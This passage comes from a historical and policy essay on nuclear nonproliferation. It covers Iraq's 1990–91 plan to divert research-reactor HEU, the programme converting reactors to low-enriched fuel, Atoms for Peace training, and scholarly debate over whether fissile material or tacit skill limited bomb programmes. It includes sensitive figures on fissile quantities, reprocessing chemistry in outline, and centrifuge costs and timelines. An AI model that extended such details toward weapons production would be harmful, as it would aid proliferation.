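| Total | about 84% | 39.5 kg | 33.2 kg |

The amounts are for the fuel before the reactors had burned any of it. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* lists the unused Soviet fuel as only 50% enriched, but Albright's figure matches the Soviet export limit.

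On paper, the total was a third more than the significant quantity of 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The unused and lightly used fuel alone held about 22 kilograms. According to NTI, an American nuclear security non-profit, the IAEA allowed for what the reactors had consumed and what Iraq would lose in processing, and estimated that Iraq could have extracted about 25 kilograms of HEU. That was probably enough for one bomb, and Albright thought a second would have been difficult.

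Iraqi officials later admitted that they had planned to divert the fuel after the IAEA's routine inspection in November 1990. Thorne, a senior official in the agency's safeguards department, explained after the war that it inspected Tuwaitha only twice a year. Iraq would therefore have had about six months before the next visit, and the agency estimated that converting unused HEU for use in a weapon would take only weeks.

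Iraqi engineers planned to process one fuel element a day, starting with the 107 that were unused or lightly used. They had fitted out a French-supplied laboratory for the work and were ready to begin in mid-January 1991. At that rate they would have finished these easier elements in early May, about when the inspectors were due back.

The allied bombing campaign that began on 17 January destroyed the laboratory. By then the engineers had cut the ends off one unused French element but had not extracted any uranium. The programme was already months late for other reasons. Iraq wanted to enrich the Soviet fuel further in a set of about 50 centrifuges, but many of its rotors were faulty, and the United Nations embargo kept it from importing the machine it needed to make more. It was also considering using the uranium without further enrichment, but its scientists had not finished designing the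 explosive device. Albright put the likely completion date at the summer or end of 1991.

The inspectors might therefore have discovered the loss before Iraq had a bomb, if Iraq had let them in. They could have reported it but not taken the fuel back. They learned of the plan only in 1995, after Hussein Kamel, the general who had run it, defected. Iraq's hidden programme led governments to strengthen inspections more widely, but a better inspection of Tuwaitha would not have changed what was stored there, because the IAEA already knew about all of the HEU.

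Iraq's own enrichment plants were unlikely to produce enough HEU for a bomb before 1993, and perhaps not until several years later. The imported fuel could have given Iraq its first bomb two or more years sooner. If its reactors had run on LEU, Iraq would first have needed a working enrichment plant, which it did not have.

After the war, inspectors found that Iraqi staff had moved the used HEU fuel out of Tuwaitha at the height of the bombing and buried it in pits on farmland, the IAEA Bulletin (1992) reported. The staff showed the inspectors the pits. The IAEA removed all the HEU between November 1991 and February 1994, according to IAEA reports collected in FAS's *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*.

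### Changing the fuel

The United States began looking for a replacement for HEU long before the Iraqi plan. In 1978, four years after India's test, it set up the Reduced Enrichment for Research and Test Reactors programme at Argonne National Laboratory. Its engineers tried to develop a denser fuel, which suppliers had avoided doing in the 1950s. To fit the same amount of uranium-235 into the same space at 20% enrichment, they needed about 4.65 times as much uranium as at 93%. In practice they needed slightly more, because the extra uranium-238 absorbs neutrons.

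The programme chose an enrichment just under 20%, usually 19.75%, because much lower enrichment would have made the reactors produce more plutonium. By the late 1980s it had a dense uranium-silicon fuel that suited many reactors. Travelli reported in *Using Low-Enriched Uranium in Research Reactors* that the programme's LEU fuels could serve about 90% of the reactors that had used HEU when it began.

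American HEU exports fell from nearly 700 kilograms in 1978 to about 160 in 1990. Congress restricted them in 1992. An exporter could send HEU only if no suitable LEU fuel existed, the foreign operator promised to switch to one when it became available, and the United States was actively developing one. The United States exported none in 1995 or 1996. Most of the decline came before the 1992 law, but the law made it harder for operators to wait for a more sympathetic administration. In 2005 Congress relaxed the rules for companies making medical isotopes in Canada and Europe. All the major producers have since switched to LEU, ending the use of 40 to 50 kilograms of HEU a year, according to NTI's *Minimizing Weapons-Usable Nuclear Material* (2026).

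A converted reactor could still have old HEU in its storage pool, so the United States also offered to take fuel back. This relieved operators of the cost of storing and guarding it, and gave them a reason to cooperate with conversion. But the American policy of accepting used HEU fuel lapsed in 1988 while officials worked through environmental and budget problems, and they did not replace it until 1996. Russia agreed to a similar scheme with American money in 1999. It brought back unused fuel from Serbia, Romania, Bulgaria, Libya and other countries before it took back used fuel, which was more difficult.

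Converting the reactors China had exported required a separate effort. Its Miniature Neutron Source Reactors, which each ran on about a kilogram of HEU, were operating in Ghana, Iran, Nigeria, Pakistan and Syria in 2016. Engineers have since converted the reactors in Ghana and Nigeria and sent the old fuel back to China. Nigeria's was the last of Africa's 11 operating research reactors to use HEU, according to Nuclear News' *The ongoing effort to convert the world’s research reactors*.

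### What the reactor users objected to

Scientists who ran these reactors complained that conversion would give them fewer neutrons, cost money and require new safety studies and licences. A rival laboratory that kept HEU would have a better instrument. In 1994 users at the programme's own conference wrote to President Bill Clinton. According to Nuclear Engineering International, they said the programme was stagnating and demanded that the United States keep its promises to take back fuel and develop denser fuels so that all reactors could convert. Their complaint was at least partly that the United States was asking for sacrifices without doing its share.

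They had a case, because the Department of Energy had asked for only $300,000 for the programme in 1991, when its staff wanted $15 million over five years to develop better fuels. The department was also planning a large new research reactor that would run on HEU, though it abandoned the project in 1995, mainly because of cost. In the same year, the operators of several foreign reactors, including South Africa's SAFARI-1, were refusing to convert.

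Supporters of conversion answered that the same rule should apply to everyone. Any reactor that could use an existing LEU fuel should do so, the others should convert when a suitable fuel was ready, and nobody should build a new reactor that used HEU. This would protect operators from unfair competition. The American programme also promised not to reduce a reactor's safety or performance significantly, and its engineers kept that promise for most reactors.

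Reactors with very compact cores were much harder to convert. The best candidate fuel for them is an alloy of uranium and molybdenum, but early versions failed irradiation tests in 2004. In 2005 American officials planned to have 105 reactors converted or shut by 2014. By 2014 the list had grown to 200 and the deadline had moved to 2035. The National Academies therefore recommended in 2016 that operators of the difficult reactors switch to less enriched HEU while they waited for LEU.

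NTI now considers feasibility largely settled, because designers have shown that new high-performance reactors can meet their requirements with LEU. Designing a new reactor for LEU is easier than converting an old one built for HEU. By December 2025 Kyoto University had finished converting a Japanese critical assembly to uranium-molybdenum fuel, after a decade of work with American, French and South Korean partners. But critical assemblies run at very low power, so the conversion does not show that the fuel will survive in the most powerful reactors.

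### What was recovered, and at what cost

The Kyoto facility was the 111th reactor that the US Department of Energy had helped convert or confirmed as shut since 1978, according to *111th reactor conversion advances nuclear nonproliferation and innovation in partnership with Japan* (2025), published by the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department that runs the programme. An earlier count by Nuclear News had 71 conversions and 31 permanent closures, so roughly three in ten of these successes were closures, which ended the reactors' benefits as well as their risks.

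The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The Final Stretch* (2020) reports that by April 2020, 33 countries and Taiwan had got rid of all their HEU, and governments had removed nearly 7 tons from civilian sites. Venezuela became the 34th country in 2026. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026) notes that its reactor dated from the 1960s and was a product of Atoms for Peace. The reactor had been out of use since the early 1990s, but about 13.5 kilograms of uranium remained there until an American, Venezuelan and IAEA team removed it, according to Nuclear News' *NNSA removes HEU from legacy Venezuelan research reactor* (2026). The removal came four months after the United States overthrew and arrested President Nicolás Maduro.

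Conversion to LEU is incomplete. In 2016 the National Academies listed 74 civilian research reactors that used HEU or would do so when finished, including 32 in Russia and eight in the United States. Seven reactors, in the United States, Europe and Russia, used 80% of the HEU consumed each year. In February 2026 engineers in Kazakhstan were still developing LEU fuel for their IGR reactor, according to the National Nuclear Center of the Republic of Kazakhstan's *Advances in IGR Reactor Conversion Program* (2026). That June, American regulators met to discuss the changes needed to convert reactors at MIT, the University of Missouri and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, according to the NRC's *Closed Meeting with DOE NNSA on HEU to LEU Conversion* (2026). NTI says 24 countries still have HEU or separated plutonium. A conference paper, *Nuclear Nonproliferation via HEU Minimization*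 (2025), warns that new American uses of HEU could undermine the whole effort.

Much of the exported HEU will never come back. Reactors burned some of it, and in 2007 the United States was willing to leave about 12.3 tonnes of HEU and similar material in Belgium, Britain, Canada and France because it considered the arrangements there acceptable. The 7 tons that governments had removed by 2020 include Soviet material and still equal only about a quarter of the American exports.

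Recovering the HEU was expensive. In 2007, the United States paid $35 million to move used fuel containing 80 kilograms of HEU from the Czech Republic to Russia, or about $440,000 a kilogram. The American office that now handles conversion and removal received $496 million in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development Appropriations for Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation*. That money also paid for other work, such as disposing of surplus plutonium.

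Even so, converting reactors from HEU to LEU is the clearest case in which suppliers redesigned what they shared to remove most of the risk. Scientists at most converted reactors still had neutrons for their research, while their governments no longer held material that they or a thief could quickly turn into a bomb. LEU offers less protection in a country with an enrichment plant, because enriching uranium to 20% takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade. Suppliers could also have avoided much of the expense by investing in denser fuel before they exported HEU, since they had started with a 20% limit and knew why it mattered.

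## Training foreign scientists and publishing nuclear knowledge

Under Atoms for Peace, governments published research they had kept secret and taught thousands of foreign scientists and engineers. Suppliers could count the highly enriched uranium they had exported, replace it with safer fuel and ship some of it home, but they could not do this with the knowledge they had shared.

### What became public at Geneva

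The United Nations held a conference in Geneva on the peaceful uses of atomic energy from 8 to 20 August 1955. The 1,428 delegates came from 73 countries and exchanged more than 1,000 papers, according to *Difficulties in Determining If Nuclear Training of Foreigners Contributes to Weapons Proliferation* (1979), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the American government for Congress. The United States and other countries had previously classified much of the information in these papers.

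The disclosures included American chemists' method for reprocessing used fuel, which separates the plutonium with an oily solvent, tributyl phosphate. Operators dissolve the fuel in nitric acid and mix it with the solvent, which takes up the uranium and plutonium and leaves nearly all the radioactive waste in the acid. They then alter the plutonium chemically so that it passes back into acid while the uranium stays in the solvent. This process, known as PUREX, became the world standard. After Geneva, a country that wanted plutonium no longer had to work out the chemistry itself, but it still had to build a plant that people could run from behind thick shielding. This took India from 1958 to 1964, even with American designs.

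In *Atoms for Peace, Scientific Internationalism and Scientific Intelligence*, Krige treats the conference as a tool of American foreign policy, where scientists appealed to the international character of science partly to serve national interests.

The United States kept publishing after Geneva. Between 1954 and 1968 it gave away 87 libraries of unclassified atomic energy reports, each with about 60,000 documents, to 62 countries and five international organisations. It held a symposium on reprocessing in 1959 and later lent a full-time consultant to a European reprocessing plant in Belgium. By the late 1970s it had declassified nearly all the basic chemistry and practical technology of reprocessing, though it still withheld some details about fuel from military reactors.

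### Schools, laboratories and fellowships

The best-known training course was the International School of Nuclear Science and Engineering at Argonne National Laboratory. The laboratory declassified two buildings for the school, which opened in March 1955. According to the laboratory's history of the school, the first class had 40 students from 20 countries, all from industry. They studied how to design and operate reactors, the chemistry and metallurgy of reactor materials, and how to handle irradiated material.

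GAO found that, beyond teaching reactor operation, the school aimed to qualify some graduates to design and operate plants for processing radioactive materials. The school also encouraged countries to send small groups whose members would specialise in different subjects and together take home an understanding of the whole field. A more advanced institute replaced the school in 1960, and Oak Ridge ran a year-long course that included reprocessing and enrichment methods. All the teaching was unclassified.

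| Country | Argonne school, 1955–60 | Argonne institute, 1960–65 | Oak Ridge, 1959–65 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 30 | 75 | 16 | 121 |
| India | 15 | 50 | 8 | 73 |
| Brazil | 14 | 21 | 5 | 40 |
| Pakistan | 21 | 3 | 12 | 36 |
| Taiwan | 14 | 7 | 6 | 27 |
| South Korea | 22 | 4 | 0 | 26 |
| Israel | 9 | 5 | 4 | 18 |
| South Africa | 1 | 10 | 5 | 16 |
| Iran | 3 | 3 | 5 | 11 |
| All foreign participants | 413 | 256 | 115 | 784 |

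Many more foreigners learned by working at American government laboratories, where about 13,500 from outside the Soviet bloc took part in research between 1955 and early 1977. Only a few dozen at the three laboratories GAO visited had worked on reprocessing or enrichment. About 300 scientists from 46 foreign countries took a four-week course at Oak Ridge in handling radioisotopes, according to *United States Training of Foreign Nationals in Nuclear Science and Engineering*. Universities took over much of the teaching in the 1960s, and in the autumn of 1977 at least 666 foreigners were studying nuclear engineering at American universities.

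The IAEA also paid for fellowships. It awarded 20 in 1958 and 245 in 1959, and by 2006 it was placing 1,697 fellows and scientific visitors a year, according to its *Technical Cooperation Report for 2006* (2007). The IAEA's *Fifty Years of Technical Cooperation* (2007) counts about 12,570 person-years of training for fellows between 1958 and 2006, an average of about 257 a year worldwide. Much of that training had little to do with reactors or fuel. In 2006, 29% of the technical cooperation budget went to human health and less than 3% to nuclear power.

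A small part of the fellowship programme was much closer to weapons. Of the 5,713 fellowships the IAEA awarded up to 1976, 65 were in reprocessing. Indians received 14 of them, more than any other nationality, and Argentines received 12. The agency awarded 38 of the 65 in 1975, the year after India's nuclear explosion, and seven of those went to Indians.

### Where the trainees went

The IAEA Bulletin reported that many of the more than 16,000 people who trained in the first three decades of the agency's fellowships and visits were running nuclear institutions at home. In most countries those institutions never worked on weapons. The Atomic Energy Commission tracked its early trainees' careers to see whether they were using their skills, but by 1979 the American government no longer routinely kept such records. It is therefore hard to say what share of the trainees later worked on weapons,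 though some individual cases are well known.

P. K. Iyengar is the clearest Indian example of a scientist who trained abroad and later worked on nuclear explosives. In the 1950s he went to Canada's Chalk River laboratory, where he learned to study solids by scattering a reactor's neutrons off them. This was basic physics with no direct use in a bomb. In the late 1960s he visited Dubna in the Soviet Union and saw a research reactor that ran on plutonium. He then led the development of a small plutonium reactor at Trombay, called Purnima, which started in 1972 and let Indian physicists measure the behavior of fast neutrons in plutonium. Iyengar became one of the leaders of the team that built the nuclear device India tested in 1974.

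Some leading members of the Indian programme had studied abroad before Atoms for Peace existed. Raja Ramanna, who directed the work on the device, earned his doctorate in London in the 1940s. Homi Sethna, who oversaw construction of the reprocessing plant, had studied chemical engineering at the University of Michigan. Rajagopala Chidambaram, another senior member of the team, trained entirely in India.

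India planned early to train its own specialists. In WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Raja Ramanna* (1987), Ramanna described a 1944 letter in which Homi Bhabha promised that when atomic energy became economic, India would "not be found wanting in trained people". In 1957 Bhabha's establishment at Trombay opened a one-year training school that recruited 250 graduates annually and hoped to raise the number to 350. One year's intake was more than three times the number of Indians who attended the Argonne and Oak Ridge schools in a decade.

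The Trombay school still benefited from foreign help. *The Atomic Energy Establishment Trombay*, an official account from about 1959, says that a scientist from Harwell, the British atomic research centre, supervised the setup of the radiochemistry laboratory, where chemists learned to handle highly radioactive material. Another British scientist helped direct the work. A few experienced foreigners could therefore improve the training of hundreds of Indians who never left the country. India would probably have had enough engineers without the American schools, but it would have had fewer specialists and might have had them later.

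Pakistan relied more on foreign training. GAO's list of prominent Argonne alumni includes the chairman of Pakistan's Atomic Energy Commission, who in 1979 was Munir Ahmad Khan. He studied general reactor science and engineering at Argonne, then spent more than a decade at the IAEA. After taking over the commission in 1972, he directed its work on a bomb design and on plutonium. The list also includes the heads of South Africa's Atomic Energy Board and of its Uranium Enrichment Corporation, whose plant later made the HEU for the country's bombs. Argonne's unclassified courses gave future managers a grounding in the field, though they would not have taught anyone to build that plant.

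### How training could help a weapons programme

Critics of Atoms for Peace can argue that civilian training helped spread nuclear weapons even if nobody taught bomb design. A country that already has people who can run a reactor, handle plutonium and measure neutrons will spend less and get results sooner if it later decides to build weapons. The civilian budget has already paid for their education, and the government can move them to weapons work without announcing it. An American defence panel concluded in 1976 that training was one of the most effective ways to transfer technology abroad.

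Training also creates contacts, which can outlast good relations between governments. *From the Peaceful Atom to the Peaceful Explosion*, a study of India's nuclear relations with France, found that personal ties between the two countries' scientists kept cooperation going when the foreign ministries disagreed. A scientist who knows foreign colleagues can ask them which equipment works, who sells it and which approaches have failed.

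Nuclear courses nevertheless cover only a small part of what a weapons programme needs. GAO obtained the professional backgrounds of 1,153 people in weapons programmes at the Livermore and Los Alamos laboratories. Only 75, about one in fifteen, came from specifically nuclear fields. Another 380 were general physicists, 217 were mechanical engineers and 138 were chemists or chemical engineers. A country could train most of these people at an ordinary university. GAO cautioned that American designers already had a supply of fissile material, whereas a new programme would have to produce it and might need more nuclear specialists.

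Laboratory officials told GAO that most foreign researchers arrived highly trained, many with doctorates, and learned little that mattered for weapons. University professors said they taught principles, not the practical techniques of running an enrichment or reprocessing plant. Both groups had an interest in keeping their foreign researchers and students, but published theory does leave out much of the tacit knowledge people acquire by doing the work. GAO concluded that nobody could accurately estimate what American training had contributed to the spread of weapons.

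### Hymans's case for the opposite effect

Training can also weaken a weapons programme, as Hymans (2011) argued from the history of Yugoslavia in *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation*. He disputed the assumption that recipients keep whatever suppliers give them. Development researchers had long known that technical aid could lead a poor country's best people to move abroad.

Hymans borrowed a scheme from the economist Albert Hirschman, who wrote that people unhappy with an organisation can stay loyal, complain or leave. Foreign contacts make loyalty to a secret bomb project less attractive to a scientist, because someone with an international reputation would have to stop publishing and take up work that foreign colleagues disapprove of. Complaining becomes safer, because those colleagues would notice if the government punished the scientist, and leaving becomes easier,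 because foreign laboratories already know whom they want to hire.

Yugoslavia received a great deal of nuclear aid. The Soviet Union built it a 6.5-megawatt heavy-water reactor, the United States provided a smaller reactor and equipment for extracting plutonium on an experimental scale, and Norway trained its staff in reprocessing. Yugoslav scientists separated their first small quantities of plutonium in 1966. In 1974, a few weeks after India's explosion, President Josip Broz Tito ordered his scientists to build a bomb. They had made essentially no progress by the time he died in 1980.

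By then many of the best people had left. Yugoslavia sent 440 scientists abroad for specialised training in the 1950s, and although most of them came back, many of the most talented did not. Seven men led the three main nuclear institutes in the programme's first decade. By 1964 all seven had resigned and five had left the country. Bogdan Povh, a physicist who had studied in California, had not planned to emigrate. In 1962 he left for Germany on a tourist visa after his director stopped him from attending foreign conferences.

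Others stayed and resisted. Ivan Supek, the head of the Zagreb institute, opposed importing the Soviet reactors and tried to keep his staff out of weapons work. He built up his reputation abroad so that the secret police chief in charge of the programme would find it hard to get rid of him. While in Norway, Dragoslav Popović had measured how readily neutrons split uranium-235, a figure the nuclear powers had guarded closely. He returned home, but in 1961 he became the IAEA's director of safeguards and helped get Yugoslavia to accept inspection.

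### How much one case can prove

The departures of the 1950s are Hymans's best evidence. Yugoslavia tightly restricted emigration then, so young scientists probably could not have left without foreign scholarships. The later exodus is harder to attribute to Atoms for Peace. The government opened its borders in about 1965 and halved the nuclear budget in 1966, and either change would have sent scientists abroad. Planning for a reactor to make bomb-grade plutonium had already stopped in 1961, on an order that apparently came from Tito. Hymans himself considers bad organisation and management the main reason the programme failed.

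Hymans calls Yugoslavia a hard test for his theory because it received so much aid under such weak controls. But it was also a small country with a badly run programme, which is where the theory predicts the most damage. India had far more scientists and managed them better, and he accepts that it could lose many people and still benefit from foreign training. No more than about 75 scientists and engineers built India's 1974 device, so a few returning specialists could matter more than the loss of hundreds of others.

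Evidence from other countries is mixed. GAO interviewed 36 foreigners doing nuclear research at American laboratories and found that they typically planned to become citizens. But in a sample of 23 former IAEA fellows, 18 had returned to their old jobs, and 16 of those 18 said their current duties used their training. Statistical studies disagree about the effect of civilian aid as a whole. Yugoslavia shows that training and equipment can fail to produce a capable weapons programme, and that foreign ties can make a weak one worse, but one case cannot establish that this is the usual result. That would require following trainees from several countries, including some with well-run programmes.

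### Why suppliers cannot take training back

After India's explosion, suppliers became more careful about whom they taught. In 1976 at least three American institutions refused to train a South African scientist in a laser method of enrichment. From 1977 the IAEA gave training in sensitive technologies only if the trainee's government accepted safeguards on the facilities that would benefit. Argonne National Laboratory also changed what it taught. Its courses for the IAEA, which about 4,000 people have attended since 1976, cover subjects such as planning a nuclear power programme, according to the laboratory's *International Programs*. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2009) called for the IAEA's aid programme to do more about proliferation risks.

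These measures affected only future trainees. Inspectors can count fuel rods and a government can close a reactor, as India closed CIRUS, but safeguards do not cover what an engineer has learned, as Wohlstetter had pointed out. In 1979 GAO advised the American government to consider withdrawing its most sensitive publications from further distribution, but foreign libraries had held copies for years. Refusing new students would not have achieved much either, because at least 23 other countries offered nuclear training by 1977. It would also have been awkward under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members had promised each other the fullest possible exchange of peaceful nuclear technology.

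Countries lose knowledge as people retire and skills go unused. Someone who attended Argonne at thirty in 1957 turned sixty in 1987, but by then a country with a school like Trombay's had trained successors. A supplier could speed up this loss only by hiring the scientists away, as Western laboratories did in Yugoslavia, though they weren't trying to stop a bomb.

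## Whether know-how or fissile material held weapons programmes back

How much a reactor or a training course helped a weapons programme depended on what the programme lacked. If fissile material was the main obstacle, the exports of reactors, heavy water and fuel mattered most. If skill was the obstacle, the schools and fellowships may have helped more. If a determined state could easily get both, civilian aid saved it little time. Scholars have defended all three positions, partly because their evidence comes from different decades.

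### The case for material

The Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, had cost about $1.9 billion by the end of 1945. More than 80% went to the uranium plants at Oak Ridge and the plutonium works at Hanford, and about 4% to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed and assembled the bombs. The supply of fissile material also limited how fast the programme could move. The United States used its uranium bomb without first testing the design because it could not produce enough uranium-235 for a second one before January 1946, according to Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal on intelligence.

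In the spring of 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory in California began testing whether design was a serious obstacle. Officials were worried about the "Nth country", meaning whichever state might be next to build a bomb. The laboratory asked two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon from published literature alone. A third, Robert Selden, joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the next year. They had little or no experience even in nuclear physics, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019).

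The National Security Archive (2025) has published the parts of the records that the government will release. The physicists had to avoid all classified information, though they could use the laboratory's computers. They communicated with their supervising committee only in writing, because a surprised expression might have told them they were on the right track. The laboratory had expected the work to take a year, but it took three years and about three person-years of effort. Afterwards, James Frank, a veteran weapons designer, told them that their bomb would have worked, with a force of the same order as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

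The physicists' report also estimated what their imaginary country would have to spend, and called plutonium production "the major expense". Making 50 kilograms would take a 200-megawatt reactor and plants to process the uranium and plutonium. These would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, and the country could then make five to ten weapons a year. Production would need several hundred staff, about a hundred times as many people as the two or three who could design the weapon. CIRUS had a fifth of the power of the reactor in this estimate, so Canada gave India a good part of what would have been an Nth country's main expense.

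The experiment ended with a design on paper, so nobody had to machine plutonium, make the other parts or get them to fit together. The physicists weren't typical either. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, since these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. The result shows that secrecy about design could not hold back a state with a few very good physicists, but it doesn't show how long such a state would need to build the weapon.

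### Skills that documents do not convey

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi put much more weight on that last stage. They distinguish explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, from tacit knowledge, which people usually acquire by working beside someone who already has it. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". In a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they argue that if the practical skills of bomb-building exist only in the people who practise them, a world that stopped building bombs could lose those skills.

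Dennis collected historical evidence that tacit knowledge is important. In the 1930s, physicists outside Berkeley could read the Berkeley group's many papers on the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, but they generally needed someone who had worked on one there to get their own running. When the United States opened Livermore in 1952, its designers had access to everything Los Alamos had written down, but their first two test devices failed. The American laboratories need about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a creative weapons designer. Even at the height of the Cold War, they had only about 50 people at that level.

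Foreign programmes that obtained American designs also had to relearn much of the work. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed documents from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union, but the Soviets still took four years to build a bomb, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project. Press reports say that China gave Pakistan a bomb design and enough HEU for two weapons in 1982. Dennis thinks this did little to speed up Pakistan's own bomb, because the Pakistanis still had to learn how to make one.

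Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The Soviet Union had to build a nuclear industry in those four years, and much of that industry existed to produce material, so the case supports the view that fissile material was the constraint at least as well. Livermore's designers failed partly because they tried something different from the Los Alamos weapons. The ten-year apprenticeship trains people to refine an advanced arsenal, but a new nuclear state needs just one crude bomb that works. The Pakistani case is better evidence, since it involved both material and a design, but it rests on press reports.

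Dennis claims only that a programme without tacit knowledge will fail more often at first, cost more and take longer. He doubts that lacking it would stop a programme. He also points out that the need for it shrinks as manufacturers build the skill into equipment. For example, a common method of copying DNA once depended on one technician in each laboratory with "golden hands", but laboratories now buy a machine that does it.

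If tacit knowledge matters, some kinds of civilian aid were more useful to a weapons programme than others. The libraries of reports that the United States gave away would have helped less than a few years working in a laboratory, or than a reactor and a radiochemistry laboratory at home where a country's own staff could learn from their mistakes. Dennis names India and Israel as the two countries that seem to have used knowledge from their civilian programmes in their weapons work.

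### Bad management and unhelpful help

Skilled people also need an organisation that lets them work. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), Hymans, whose study of Yugoslavia found that foreign ties drained a weak programme, calculates that successful bomb programmes begun before 1970 took about seven years on average. Successful programmes begun later took about seventeen, and most of the programmes begun later failed. If technology had been the obstacle, the later programmes should have been faster, because the technology was better known by then. Hymans blames the way many of them were run. Where a ruler can promote, dismiss or imprison scientists at will, scientists hide bad news and chase quick results, and the good ones stop caring or leave.

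The later programmes also faced export controls and inspections that hardly existed in the 1950s, and Israel bombed Iraq's reactor. Hymans's averages cannot separate the effects of these pressures from those of bad management. But inspections and embargoes do not explain Yugoslavia's failure.

Alexander Montgomery, a political scientist at Reed College, argues that foreign help can make such a programme slower still. As Montgomery explains in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, a machine or a set of plans carries assumptions about the factories, materials and engineers of the country it came from. A recipient without these may spend years trying to make the import work when it could have built something simpler. His main examples are the countries that used the centrifuge technology of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani metallurgist who stole European plans and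 later sold equipment abroad. (A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas.)

Pakistan dropped a simpler centrifuge project in favour of Khan's plans, which were incomplete and inaccurate and described a model that its European owner had already abandoned. Pakistan took about six years to complete a design, while countries that developed a simple centrifuge by themselves took about two on average. Libya and Iran then bought the same troublesome technology, some of it as used and broken parts. Iran realised that the design was poor but could not test a new one until 2009. Because the customers all used the same parts, intelligence agencies could trace their orders, and by 2000 American and British agencies knew that Khan was supplying Libya. Montgomery concludes that the spread of this technology turned out to be a success for nonproliferation.

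North Korea fits Montgomery's argument less well. It chose a better Pakistani centrifuge model and was probably making the parts itself by 2009. Montgomery replies that the country's first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium, so the centrifuges did not bring that test forward. They probably did enlarge the arsenal that followed.

The comparison of six years with two also has a selection problem, the reverse of the usual one. Montgomery observes that states that seek help are often those least able to use it. If so, Pakistan, which did get its bomb, might have been slow with its own design as well, and Libya might have produced nothing at all. His cases establish fairly well that plans and parts are of little help without people to teach their use.

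Atoms for Peace and similar programmes usually provided teachers, as Canada did with CIRUS. A civilian supplier wants its plant to work and has no reason to hide how it works. So the argument that help slows a programme down applies much better to the black market than to the open programmes of the 1950s and 1960s.

### Kemp's challenge

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT who once advised the State Department, thinks that shortages of material and skill hold states back much less than they once did. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argued that nearly any state can now develop a basic centrifuge without foreign help or controlled materials. He studied the history of about twenty national programmes and, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*, interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. He concluded that the technical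 barrier had been real but gradually disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s.

The centrifuge owed little to American aid. The Manhattan Project gave up on centrifuges in 1944. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian physicist, helped make them practical in the early 1950s while he was a prisoner in the Soviet Union, and went west after his release. In 1958 and 1959 he demonstrated his work at the University of Virginia, and the reports on that project were unclassified. *Zippe's Centrifuges* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes how the United States tried to make the subject secret again from 1960. By then the important advances were coming from non-Americans working outside the United States, so the new secrecy mainly restricted American researchers.

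Kemp's figures suggest that the development work was modest. In a 2025 lecture at MIT, he said that countries had taken about 24 months on average to get from nothing to a centrifuge good enough for a plant that could make a bomb, which is faster than building a research reactor. He often cites Australia's programme, the slowest on record, which succeeded in about six years with no more than six people, none of whom had worked in a relevant field. According to Jenkins in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, 13 of twenty states that built enrichment facilities did so without outside help; Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) gives the number as 14.

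Centrifuge plants are also small. The enrichment plant that the United States built at Oak Ridge during the war covered 44 acres, employed 12,000 people and used three times as much electricity as Detroit. Kemp says that centrifuges with the same output would now fit in a school gymnasium. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes Kemp as putting the price of a plant that could make one bomb's worth of uranium a year at as little as $20 million in 2014.

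The Nth Country report's $60 million is roughly $425 million in 2014 prices. At five to ten weapons a year, that is about $43 million to $85 million for each weapon of annual capacity. Centrifuge enrichment was therefore perhaps two to four times cheaper per bomb. The smallest useful centrifuge plant was about twenty times cheaper than a large reactor and far easier to hide.

Foreign governments often did not notice these plants for years. According to Kemp, American intelligence took about six years to learn of Iran's centrifuge programme, 16 for Libya's and 21 for China's. It took 34 years to conclude officially that the Soviet Union, the country it watched most closely, had centrifuges. North Korea revealed its programme after about 26 years. The Americans discovered the Iranian and Libyan programmes by watching the people involved, not by detecting a plant. MIT News reported that Kemp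 and Joshua Pollack, a security consultant, also found signs in public sources that North Korea might have got round the restrictions on technology for making centrifuges.

Kemp and his critics both note limits to his argument. His 24 months cover only the time until a country is ready to build its plant. It must still build and run the plant, and then make a weapon. His sample consists of countries that succeeded, so it gives little evidence about those that would have failed. Several of them, such as Australia, Italy and Sweden, had strong industries, so his claim that most developing countries could do the same is partly an extrapolation. Kemp accepts, as Hymans does, that a state must know how to run a research programme, and that Libya and possibly Iraq did not.

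Detection may also have improved since the cases Kemp cites. He says a centrifuge plant gives off no suspicious heat, but Montgomery says heat probably led to the discovery of a secret North Korean enrichment site at Kangson. A secret plant today would also have to escape the notice of many more satellites and amateur image analysts than Libya's did.

Kemp would keep export controls. They still make it harder to build advanced centrifuges or take other routes to a bomb, and they add to the troubles of badly run programmes. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, agrees that controls can only delay a centrifuge programme, by forcing a country to do its own development and find its own mistakes. A delay of a few years can still be useful if diplomats use it to change a government's mind. Both men think the main long-term defence is to reduce states' reasons for wanting a bomb.

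### How the obstacle changed

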